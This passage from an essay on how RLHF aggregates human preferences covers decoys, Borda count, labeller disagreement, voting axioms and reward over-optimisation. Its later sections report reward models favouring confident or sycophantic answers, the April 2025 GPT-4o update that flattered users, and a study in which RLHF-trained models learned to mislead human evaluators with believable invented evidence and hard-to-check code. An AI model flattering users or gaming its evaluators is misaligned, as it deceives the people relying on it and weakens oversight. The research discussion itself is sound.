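The order of the options changed much less with the question than the gaps between them did. The models' answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite offers in only 2–12.5% of cases. The change in the gaps matters for RLHF because a penalised policy depends on the gaps between rewards. Still, these models were estimating what a person would pay, not judging chat answers. Ford and colleagues tested no people, who might be just as inconsistent, or more so.

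### When other answers change the choice

A labeller's choice between two answers can also depend on what else is shown, as with the paraphrase that violated Luce's rule. A decoy can have a similar effect.

Suppose a labeller wants a sober answer half the time and a lively one the other half. He sees one sober answer and two paraphrases of the same lively answer. If he compared them in pairs, the sober answer would win 50% of the time against either paraphrase, a utility gap of zero. With all three on the screen, the result depends on what developers record:

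- If he picks only the best, he picks the sober answer half the time and each paraphrase a quarter of the time. Luce's rule then puts the sober answer 0.69 above the lively ones.
- If he ranks all three and developers fit the Plackett–Luce model, the sober answer ends up 0.25 below the lively ones, because it comes last whenever he wants something lively.
- If developers split his rankings into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, the gap is zero again.

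Decoys can distort the fitted rewards even when rankings are split into pairs. A decoy is an option that is clearly worse than one of the others but not clearly worse than the rest. Suppose labellers split evenly between a long, accurate answer and a short, vague one. Adding a third answer that is as long as the first but slightly less accurate makes the first look better by comparison. If 60% of labellers then rank the first above the short one, the fitted gap between those two rises from 0 to 0.41. The reward model scores each answer without the decoy as input, so the whole gap counts as a difference in quality.

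When a labeller ranks nine answers, the other seven answers might influence each of the 36 resulting comparisons. Answers from the same language model often resemble one another, so those seven are likely to include near-duplicates and slightly worse versions. InstructGPT's labellers rated each answer separately before ranking, which may have reduced this influence. Showing only two answers at a time removes it within a question, though labellers may still remember the previous question.

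### Scoring pairs instead of answers

A pairwise preference model takes a prompt and two answers together and returns the probability that a labeller would pick the first answer. Its predictions for A over B and B over C need not determine its prediction for A over C, so it can represent cycles.

A pairwise model may favour whichever answer comes first. Developers can correct for this by running it in both orders and taking half the difference between the two outputs. It also needs more computation. To compare 64 answers to one prompt, a reward model computes 64 scores, but a pairwise model has to evaluate 2,016 pairs.

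Giving each answer two numbers instead of one avoids most of this cost. If A has the numbers (a₁, a₂) and B has (b₁, b₂), let the log-odds of picking A over B be

a₁b₂ − a₂b₁.

Swapping the answers reverses the sign of the log-odds, so the model has no bias towards the first position. If A has the numbers (1, 0), B has (−0.5, 0.87) and C has (−0.5, −0.87), the three answers are equally spaced points on a circle. The log-odds are then 0.87 for A over B, B over C and C over A, so each answer beats the next about 70% of the time. The network still processes each answer only once.

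Representing cycles is useful only if the data contains them. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024), which proposes a general preference model of this kind, tested it on cycles constructed from UltraFeedback's ratings. The researchers built each cycle from three answers by switching criteria between pairs. For example, honesty might favour A over B, helpfulness B over C, and one of the criteria C over A. This produced four datasets of 216 to 363 examples, which can be used to test whether a model can learn cycles, but not to estimate how often labellers produce them.

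### Nash learning from human feedback

A pairwise model does not score single answers, so it gives developers no reward to maximise. Nash learning from human feedback compares policies with each other instead of seeking a high average reward. Two policies answer the same prompt, and the pairwise model gives the probability that a labeller would pick the first policy's answer. Raheja and Pochhi define the goal as a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

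If one answer beats every other, this policy always gives that answer. This is an advantage even when preferences contain no cycles. In the earlier example, Nash learning would choose X, which labellers preferred to both Y and Z, although the Bradley–Terry model ranked Y first.

If preferences form a cycle, the policy has to mix its responses. Suppose labellers pick A over B 90% of the time, B over C 60% and C over A 60%. With equal numbers of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model ranks A first, and a policy trained with a weak drift penalty nearly always gives A. Another policy that always gives C would beat it about 60% of the time. The Nash policy, ignoring any drift penalty, gives A and B a sixth of the time each and C two-thirds of the time, and no other policy can beat it more than half the time.

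That guarantee lowers the win rate against some rivals. Against one that gives the three answers equally often, always giving A wins 60% of the time, while the Nash policy wins 50%. The Nash policy protects against the worst possible rival, which makes sense if developers expect a competitor to exploit any weakness. But a person asking about vaccines isn't trying to find an answer that would beat the one she got, and she may get a different answer if she asks again.

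Training is also harder, because the policy learns at each step to beat its current self. In a cycle, it can move from A to C, from C to B and back to A without settling. Raheja and Pochhi describe a method called EGPO that addresses this with extragradient steps. It takes a trial step, computes an update there, and applies that update from the original position. In theory, the final policy converges to the solution, so developers don't have to average all the policies from training.

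### Reasons to keep one scale

The case for these alternatives depends on how common strong cycles are, and evidence from people suggests they are not very common. Ford and colleagues summarise the older research as showing that people's intransitive choices cluster among options of nearly equal value, and that gross violations of transitivity are rare after allowing for noise. If that holds for chat answers, a reward model that gives similar scores to the answers in a cycle is roughly right, and it matters little which one the policy favours. When developers ask about each pair in a symmetric cycle of three answers equally often, and the reference model gives the three answers equal probability, an ordinary penalised policy and the Nash policy both give each answer a third of the time.

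People may also not want a model to reproduce the cycles in their preferences. When Tversky explained transitivity to his students, they said they were almost certain their own choices had been transitive. Someone who thinks this way would probably treat a cycle as a mistake to correct.

Developers can keep a single scale and still remove cycles caused by switching between qualities if they ask labellers about each quality separately and then fix the weights. In the vaccine example, let the best answer on each quality score 2, the middle one 1 and the worst 0, and count accuracy twice. A then scores 5, B 4 and C 3, so no cycle is possible. But the labellers didn't choose those weights, and if brevity counted twice instead of accuracy, B would come first.

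## Labellers who disagree with one another

Labellers who weigh accuracy, brevity and tone differently will rank the same answers differently, even if each is consistent. The usual reward model is fitted as if they all shared one utility function, so if 30% of labellers pick B over A, their choices count as noise around a shared preference for A.

Some lasting differences in taste don't affect the order of the fitted utilities. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that the order still matches that of people's average utilities if their deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, with mild conditions on its shape. The two orders may not match when one answer divides people and another leaves everyone lukewarm.

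### Where the disagreement comes from

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) manually sorted 100 randomly chosen disagreements from each of two datasets by cause. Labellers often wanted different lengths or formats, or answers for readers with different backgrounds. Some choices reflected personal taste. Labellers also disagreed about whether the model should have refused a request and which of two refusals was better.

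Few of these look like careless mistakes. Labellers favour longer answers on average, but some prefer short ones, and a reward model fitted to pooled labels applies the average preference to them too. Other disagreements go away with discussion, as most did among the researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' study. Ordinary RLHF data can't show how common each cause is, because most pairs have only one label.

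The preferences in the pool also depend on whom developers hire, and in a small pool each person has a lot of influence. Among the InstructGPT labellers who answered a demographic survey, the two largest nationalities, Filipino and Bangladeshi, had only about four people each. In Anthropic's early data, the main contributors each supplied about 4% of the comparisons on average. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a policy trained on pooled labels from an unrepresentative group follows "an implicit aggregation rule, not society's preferences".

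### Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out what that rule is. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a labeller's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who she is or which instructions she had.

Suppose 60% of labellers rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Each labeller always picks the answer she ranks higher, and the data doesn't record who made which choice.

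| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

A wins a majority against each of the others, but B has the highest average because everybody prefers it to C. This average is called the Borda count, and the fitted utilities rank the answers in the same order: 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. With a drift penalty of β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives the three answers equally often, the ideal policy gives B more than 95% of the time, although 60% of labellers prefer A.

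The proof is short. At the best fit, a small change in A's utility can't reduce the loss, which means that A's predicted wins must equal its actual wins:

Σ σ(u(A) − u(Y)) = Σ P(A over Y),

where both sums run over all the other answers Y. The same holds for every answer. Raising an answer's utility raises its predicted win rate against everything else, so the answer with the higher utility must be the one with the higher average.

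The result assumes that developers compare all pairs equally often, have unlimited data and let the reward model give each answer any utility. If they compare A with B twice as often as the other pairs, A and B tie, and if they compare them even more often, A comes first. Real comparisons are uneven because developers compare whatever answers the language model tends to write. In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of simulated robot pushes, most of the compared outcomes came from the model's own predictions, and the best fit differed from the Borda order in 107 of 153 conditions. Borda count is therefore only a rough guide to how RLHF handles disagreement.

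*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with the same 60–40 split, in which five people rank three colours, and calls the result counterintuitive. But choosing B over A isn't obviously wrong, since everybody ranks B first or second and 40% of people rank A last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that favouring broadly acceptable options in this way may be one reason chat models seem like a "safe average", even without explicit safety training.

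C's influence is harder to defend. Without C, A beats B by 60% to 40%. Every labeller thinks C is worse than B, yet including it moves B into first place. C could easily be a slightly worse paraphrase of B, and a language model that writes many such paraphrases would raise B's score.

Under Borda count, labellers can also get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who favour A pretended to prefer C to B, the averages would become 0.6 for A, 0.5 for C and 0.4 for B, so A would come first. Paid contractors have little reason to do this, but users who care how a chat model answers political questions might.

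### A slight majority against a strong minority

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that advises high-school students on applying to college. Its developers ask users whether they prefer answers that mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Most users are well off and slightly prefer answers about something else. For the rest, the information may determine whether they can afford college.

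Say 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility when the answer mentions the grant and 20% gain 50. Mentioning it raises average utility by 9.2. But 80% of comparisons favour leaving it out, so the reward model scores the answer without it 1.39 higher. If the reference model is equally likely to give either answer, the ideal policy at β = 0.1 mentions the grant about once in a million answers.

The reward model doesn't capture how much the grant matters because each user in this example always chooses the option she prefers, however weak or strong her preference. More data doesn't help. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that always infers the same utilities from the same comparisons can correctly rank options by their average utility across people in every case.

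In the 60–40 example, suppose the majority values A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0, while the minority values B at 1, C at 0.9 and A at 0. B's average is then 0.94 and A's is 0.6. If the majority instead values B at only 0.1, every comparison comes out the same, but B's average falls to 0.46 and A becomes the better choice.

Giving more weight to strong preferences can mean catering to the people with the most extreme ones, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be quite dangerous.

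### Breaking the rules of voting

Economists often judge voting methods by conditions that any reasonable method should meet. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) applied two of these conditions to reward models in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. Pareto optimality requires that if every labeller prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority preferences between pairs of answers form a ranking, the rewards follow that ranking, provided the reward model can represent it.

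The 60–40 example breaks the majority condition, since the majorities rank the answers A, B, C and the reward model ranks them B, A, C. It doesn't break Pareto optimality. A reward model that can give each answer any utility always satisfies Pareto optimality if every pair appears equally often. Ge and colleagues prove that a linear reward model, which scores answers by a weighted sum of fixed features, can break both conditions. This holds for the Bradley–Terry loss and a wide range of other losses, even when developers have everyone's full ranking.

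Training can reverse even a unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain how with an example that needs only one labeller, who cares five times as much about clarity as about detail. Answer D has one unit more detail than E and is equally clear. Answer F has 0.1 units less detail than E and 0.1 more clarity. She ranks them D, F, E from best to worst. If the squares of the two weights must add up to 1, the best fit gives detail a weight of about 0.998 and clarity about 0.06, because D's large lead in detail affects the loss most. E then scores higher than F, although she prefers F.

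Ordinary training doesn't fix the size of the weights like this, but disagreement has a similar effect, since large weights increase the loss on any pair that divides labellers. Hollender and Kraiczy show that more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and simple neural networks of any fixed width, can still reverse unanimous preferences. Their proofs construct answers specifically to make each size of model fail, so they don't show how often this happens in practice. They also prove that linear reward models preserve unanimous preferences in an idealised case where the compared answers differ in every direction equally often and by the same amount, although the rewards can contradict the majority even then.

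In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) measured how often linear reward models reverse majority preferences in real rankings. They used data from the Habermas Machine, in which groups of five people each ranked four AI-written statements about a topic. A model fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss reversed 22.71% of the non-unanimous majority preferences and 2.24% of the unanimous ones. A method that directly penalises reversals reduced these rates to 1.72% and 0.44%. They counted reversals among the same preferences they had used for fitting, so the results don't show which method would do better on new statements. A reward model that adjusts its whole network might also do better than one limited to fixed features.

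### How much average utility RLHF can lose

Following the majority wouldn't help in the Pell Grant case, because the majority's preference causes the problem there. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) uses average utility as the standard instead. It defines a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, for the population where this ratio is largest.

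They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person's choices are noisy, with A beating B with probability σ(k(u(A) − u(B))), where u is that person's own utility function. A larger k means less noise. This is more hopeful than the Pell Grant example because people with strong preferences choose more consistently, so their choices reveal something about how strong those preferences are.

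The comparisons still understate how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Let k be 5. A person who values A 0.2 above B picks it 73% of the time, and a person who values it 1 above B picks it 99.3% of the time. The second preference is five times as strong, but its margin over 50% is only about twice as large. Now suppose 70% of people value A at 0.2 and B at 0, while the other 30% value A at 0 and B at 1. B's average utility is 0.30 and A's is 0.14, but A wins about 51% of comparisons. If the pick rates are exact and the drift penalty is weak enough, RLHF almost always gives A and loses more than half of the achievable average utility.

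If each person makes one comparison, every method has a worst-case distortion of at least about k/2. Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats, achieves this minimum. RLHF's distortion is at least about k when the policy's drift from the reference model is not limited. When drift is limited, the distortion can grow exponentially with k, and it is unbounded for some ways of choosing which answers to compare.

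These figures assume unlimited comparisons for a single prompt and a policy that can assign any probabilities to its answers. They also describe the worst possible population, which may be very different from the users of a real chat model. I take them as a reason to measure the loss rather than as an estimate of it.

### Whether one label per pair solves the problem

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defends ordinary practice. It argues that RLHF breaks many rules of voting but still works well because most pairs of answers have only one label. If every pair in a set of answers has exactly one label, and one answer wins all its comparisons, the reward model ranks that answer first.

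This follows from the Borda result, because an answer that wins every comparison has an average of 1 and no other answer can match it. But the winner in the recorded labels may not be the population's majority winner. Suppose one randomly chosen labeller judges each pair in the 60–40 example. A, the population's majority winner, wins both its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6, so it comes first only 36% of the time. B always beats C and beats A 40% of the time, so it comes first 40% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases, the labels form a loop and all three answers tie.

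RLHF datasets also rarely compare every pair of answers to a prompt, so reward models rely on similar pairs from other prompts, which different people labelled. A network that can't fit every label individually will average over them, which brings back the problem that single labels were supposed to avoid.

When developers do have several labels for each pair, Xiao and colleagues suggest replacing them with the majority's choice before fitting. The reward model then ranks answers by how many others they beat, which puts A first in the example. But a 51% majority then counts as much as a unanimous one. When majority preferences form a loop, there may be no answer that beats all the others. Xiao and colleagues cite a proof that, even with three labellers, the chance of at least one loop approaches certainty as the number of answers grows.

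They also question whether a chat model should look for a single winner. By one of their standards, a policy should divide its answers among groups in proportion to their size, which would mean giving A 60% of the time and B 40%. With β = 1, the Bradley–Terry utilities produce a policy that gives A 38% of the time, B 51% and C 11%, even though everybody considers C worse than B.

### What would reveal the groups

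To divide answers among groups, developers need to know what the groups are, and they can't learn this from pooled comparisons. Suppose half of labellers rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Labellers then split 50–50 on every pair. They would still do so if the halves instead ranked the answers A, C, B and B, C, A, although the compromise would then be C rather than B. The splits would also be 50–50 if everybody chose at random.

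Two comparisons from the same person can distinguish these cases. Anyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C if B is the compromise, but prefers C to B if C is the compromise. If people choose at random, the first choice doesn't help predict the second.

Developers therefore need to record an anonymous identifier for each labeller and collect several overlapping comparisons from each one. Gölz and colleagues say that users can't be sorted into groups when the data has no identifiers and each user may supply only one comparison. Collecting more comparisons from each person isn't enough by itself, because RLHF and Nash learning don't use the information about which comparisons came from the same person. Their distortion is still at least about k/2 in the worst case.

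If developers already suspect what divides people, it can help to record that information, such as family income in the Pell Grant example. Ratings would also show how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that an ordinary regression on people's utilities recovers the average, but using ratings as utilities assumes that people rate answers on a common scale, which they often don't.

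### Reward models that allow for disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose a reward model that detects disagreement without any information about who answered. It gives each answer a distribution of utilities instead of a single score. In one version, the distribution is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the loss on a comparison that A wins is

−log Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)).

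This is Thurstone's model with a different amount of noise for each answer. A large s means that people probably disagree about the answer. Another version, called categorical, assigns a probability to each of several utility levels for every answer.

The researchers tested both on Anthropic's comparisons, where some labellers had been asked to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The reward models' input didn't include which instruction applied. The researchers checked whether each reward model scored harmful answers above safe ones on a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chat model into giving harmful help. They also measured how often each model correctly predicted labellers' choices on harmless requests.

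| Reward model | Training data | Prefers harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpful only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmless only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, average score | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, cautious score | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

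The cautious score is the first percentile of an answer's utility, so it penalises answers that divide people. Using it nearly halved the categorical model's rate of harmful preferences compared with an ordinary reward model trained on the same data, but lowered accuracy by two points. Without it, both new models did worse on jailbreaks than the ordinary one. The gain therefore came from avoiding disputed answers, which suits harmful requests but would also penalise an answer that half of users love and half dislike. The experiment tested only the reward models' scores, not chat models trained on them.

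The researchers also estimated how much of the variation in utility depends on the answer rather than on hidden context. For the bell-curve model, this share was 0.89 on the helpful data, 0.77 on the harmless data and 0.53 on the two combined. For the categorical model, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both sets of estimates correctly show more hidden context in the combined data, but they differ so much on the same comparisons that neither reliably measures how much labellers disagree.

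A mixture model instead fits a separate utility for each group. With two groups, the probability of picking A over B is

w · σ(u₁(A) − u₁(B)) + (1 − w) · σ(u₂(A) − u₂(B)),

where w is the first group's share of labellers. Developers still have to decide what to do with the groups' utilities. Suppose each group in the 60–40 example values its first choice at 2, its second at 1 and its last at 0. The highest average comes from always giving B. MaxMin-RLHF, which aims to do as well as possible for the worst-off group, would give A a third of the time and B two-thirds, so that both groups average 1.33. A personalised model would give each person her first choice, but needs enough information about her to know what that is.

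*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* says that these alternatives make the aggregation rule more explicit, but that some of their links to voting theory have appeared only in preprints and aren't settled practice. Personalising is also risky for factual questions, because someone who overlooks the false line about weight in the lively moon-landing answer would get more answers like it.

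### Extension, evidence and authority

Choosing among these methods requires deciding why labellers' judgements should count at all. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three possible roles for labellers:

- **Extension.** Labellers apply the designers' own standards to cases the designers have no time to judge. A labeller who departs from those standards has made a mistake, and the designers can overrule her.
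- **Evidence.** Labellers provide independent evidence, either about a fact, such as a safe dose of a medicine, or about a community's views, such as what people find offensive.
- **Authority.** Labellers have the right to decide because they represent the public, much as members of a legislature do. Their decision binds the designers even if the designers disagree.

Whether disagreement implies an error depends on which of these roles the labellers have. If they stand in for the designers or report on a fact, at least one side of a disagreement is wrong, and taking the majority is often a reasonable way to reduce noise. If they report on a community's views, a 60–40 split may be what the developers wanted to find out. If they have authority, the developers need a fair way to settle the split. Majority rule is one option, but in the 60–40 example it selects A while Borda count selects B,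 so the developers have to justify their choice of rule on grounds other than the training loss.

The labellers' role also determines whether high agreement is a sign of good data. Coyne argues that developers shouldn't use agreement rates to check labels when they want labellers to represent a community or have authority. Screening labellers for agreement with the researchers would defeat either purpose by removing some of the people the developers were supposed to represent.

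InstructGPT mostly fits the extension model. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they selected labellers partly for agreement with themselves. Under that model, the labellers' unrepresentative backgrounds aren't a flaw. Coyne places Anthropic's early work under the evidence model, because Bai and colleagues let workers interpret helpfulness and harmlessness for themselves and didn't select them for agreement.

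Neither project was entirely consistent about the labellers' role. Ouyang and colleagues also asked applicants which groups' sensitive content they could identify, which matters more if labellers provide independent evidence. Bai and colleagues discussed hard cases with workers in a chat channel, which mixed the researchers' judgements with the workers' own. Coyne suspects that unclear roles explain some of the low agreement in RLHF data. A labeller who has to choose the more "harmless" answer may not know whether to follow company policy, her own view or her community's.

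Unclear roles can also make it hard to tell who is responsible. A company might say that it deferred to independent experts or to the public, while keeping control by choosing, training and overruling the labellers. Coyne says that the job alone doesn't give a single labeller authority. For a group to have authority, it would need to be a random or otherwise representative sample of the public, and the developers would have to agree to accept its decisions.

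Coyne recommends dividing a judgement into parts and collecting labels for each part in a way that suits it. For the moon-landing answers, whether objects on the Moon have weight is a question of fact, so a majority that misses the mistake is wrong. Coyne would largely leave matters of style, such as how lively an answer should be, to the designers. Whether a chat model should take a position on a political controversy is a question for labellers with authority.

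Somebody still has to decide how much each part counts. Coyne accepts this and says it raises the same question of whether to leave the decision to designers or the public, or to base it on evidence.

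## Errors that labellers share

If all the labellers miss the false line about weight in answer B, they will still pass every check of agreement and consistency. The reward model will also do well on its test, because it can predict the choices of labellers left out of its training data, but it will still give answer B the higher score.

### Why more labellers don't help

Suppose a labeller's estimate of the gap between two answers is the true gap, plus an error b that all labellers share, plus a random error of her own with standard deviation s. If n labellers judge independently, the expected squared error of their average is

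b² + s²/n.

Suppose n labellers share an error b, and each also makes an independent error with standard deviation s. The typical (root-mean-square) error of their average is then √(b² + s²/n), and only the second term shrinks as n grows. With b = 0.4 and s = 2, going from 25 labellers to 2,500 reduces the typical error from 0.57 to 0.40, and adding more labellers can't bring it below 0.4.

Labellers might pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. After 10,000 comparisons, the standard error on that rate would be half a percentage point. Developers could then be sure that labellers favour the longer answer, but they couldn't tell from the choices that favouring it is a mistake.

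If labellers prefer the longer of two answers 60% of the time, the Bradley–Terry reward gap between the answers is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. With a drift penalty of β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives both answers equally often, the fine-tuned model favours the longer answer by odds of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so it gives that answer about 98% of the time.

A tilt of this size can outweigh a real difference in quality. If the shorter answer is better by 0.3, a policy trained on unbiased choices would give it about 95% of the time. With the tilt, the longer answer scores about 0.1 higher, and the policy gives the shorter one only 26% of the time.

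A high agreement rate does not rule out shared errors, because labellers who make the same error agree more often. If two answers are equally good and two labellers each independently pick the longer one with probability 60%, they agree 52% of the time. If that probability is 90%, they agree 82% of the time.

### Length and polish

In human preference data, chosen answers tend to be longer than rejected ones, though sometimes only slightly. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analysed, chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. Longer answers often contain more useful information, so these averages can't show how much of the difference comes from labellers' mistakes. People also reject longer answers fairly readily. *BiasReducer* (2026) built a test set entirely from public votes in which people rejected an answer that was at least 1.3 times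 as long as the one they chose and had at least as much formatting.

A reward model can exaggerate a bias that labellers share, or even create one they don't have. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and AI judges preferred structured answers 89.5% of the time and verbose ones 60.1% of the time. On average, superficial features like these correlated at +0.36 with trained models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. Since people slightly disliked these features, labellers are not to blame for all of the models' bias.

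Wu's experiment with reversed labels suggests the same thing. With the original labels, the correlation between an answer's length and its reward was 0.16. The correlation rose to 0.39 when he reversed half the labels, which removed all information about quality from them. A reward model apparently relies on length when it has little else to learn from.

Newer reward models sometimes have the opposite fault. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a concise correct answer, a padded correct answer and an incorrect one, averaging 171, 477 and 184 words. If length didn't matter, a reward model would prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often in both forms. The oldest model did much better when the correct answer was padded. Several of the newer ones, whose developers had curated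 the training data to remove the taste for length, did worse, and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one. (A small language model wrote the padding, so clumsy prose may explain some of the penalty.)

Reward models tend to favour answers that sound confident. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, the reward models' accuracy at choosing them over incorrect ones fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five models preferred the one without the hedge. Training a policy on these scores would therefore reward it for sounding certain, whether or not it is right.

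### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of the truth. Comparisons could encourage it, because a user who believes something false may well prefer the answer that confirms it, and so may a labeller who shares the belief.

Fein and colleagues tested each reward model for sycophancy using questions where it had given the correct option the highest score. When they added a wrong suggestion from the user, the reward models favoured the user's wrong answer in 23.7% to 63.3% of cases. The oldest model had the highest rate, but one of the newer ones reached 58.3%. These tests don't show whether the sycophancy came from labellers' choices or from the underlying language models.

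Penalising agreement with the user would do harm, because users are often right. When the user suggested the correct answer, the reward models agreed between 60.2% and 99.6% of the time, where the ideal is 100%. Fein and colleagues tried to remove the part of each model's internal representation that tracked agreement. They couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing some other loss.

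### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

By OpenAI's account, an update to GPT-4o that it released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

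According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data and changes to memory. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also says users' feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

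Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 1 unit above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 2 units higher. If the main signal has a weight of 1 and the thumbs signal a weight of 0.4, the frank answer still leads by 0.2, and at β = 0.1 the policy gives it 88% of the time. If other changes halve the weight of the main signal, the flattering answer leads by 0.3 and the policy gives the frank one 5% of the time. OpenAI's posts don't give the actual weights, and the company called its explanation an early assessment.

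Before launch, the model did well on fixed sets of test questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which largely reflect the same kind of approval that the new reward signal encouraged. A model that had learned to please users would therefore be likely to pass. No test required for launch measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

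In its shorter first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user who clicks thumbs up or down is reacting to one answer, usually long before he could know whether its advice was any good. OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, add tests for sycophancy, and let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good. The posts were published too early to include evidence of how well these measures worked.

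### Faults that labellers can't see

A developer who suspects that labellers favour long or flattering answers can at least measure length and flattery. Mistakes that labellers can't find are harder to deal with, because training can reward a policy for making its mistakes harder to spot.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people with experience of reading and question-answering had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. The researchers already knew which outputs were right and paid participants more for correct verdicts.

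They compared models of about 7 billion parameters before and after RLHF. The table shows how often people approved of wrong outputs, and how much their approval of all outputs rose.

| Task | Reward used in training | Wrong outputs approved, before | After | Rise in approval of all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Model of people's verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
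| Questions | Model of votes from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

The share of correct outputs barely rose. With the first reward, people's error rate on the questions rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than tossing a coin.

Participants used the full three minutes on the questions whether the answers came from the model before or after RLHF, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so a lack of effort doesn't explain their errors. The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more believable. Its wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test a participant wrote while failing most of the hidden ones. A detector that had spotted deliberately sabotaged code almost perfectly in earlier work did little better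 than chance on these programs.

As a control, Wen and colleagues used actual correctness as the reward. The model became more accurate, and its mistakes misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from rewards that imitated human judgement, not from reinforcement learning itself.

The time limits were tight, though many paid labellers also work quickly. The reward for programs was also a stand-in for human judgement. The researchers chose it because participants in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests per program. The models are now old, and a stronger model might make fewer mistakes or hide them better. But in 2026 Fein and colleagues measured a preference for confident wrong answers in newer reward models, so part of the same incentive remains.

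### Over-optimisation

Even if labellers shared no errors, a reward model would only approximate their choices, and training can steer the policy towards responses that the reward model scores too highly. Over-optimisation occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising during training while real quality falls.

Measuring this with people would take an enormous number of labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human labellers with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They fitted smaller reward models to most of those labels, optimised policies against the smaller models, and used the gold model to score the results.

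The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. The gold score was close to

- d(a − b·d) for best-of-N sampling, and
- d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are constants that the researchers fitted separately for each method. For best-of-N sampling, the peak is at d = a/(2b). With made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when the reward model picks the best of about 1,400 answers. Picking the best of 60,000 gives about 1.16, so the extra searching makes the result worse. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

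Random error in the reward model can't easily explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the reward model's score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting for a high score then selects equally for quality and noise, so each extra point of score brings half a point of quality on average, and quality never declines. Since the gold score did decline, the reward models must have had another kind of error, which became worse among the unusual answers that heavy optimisation finds.

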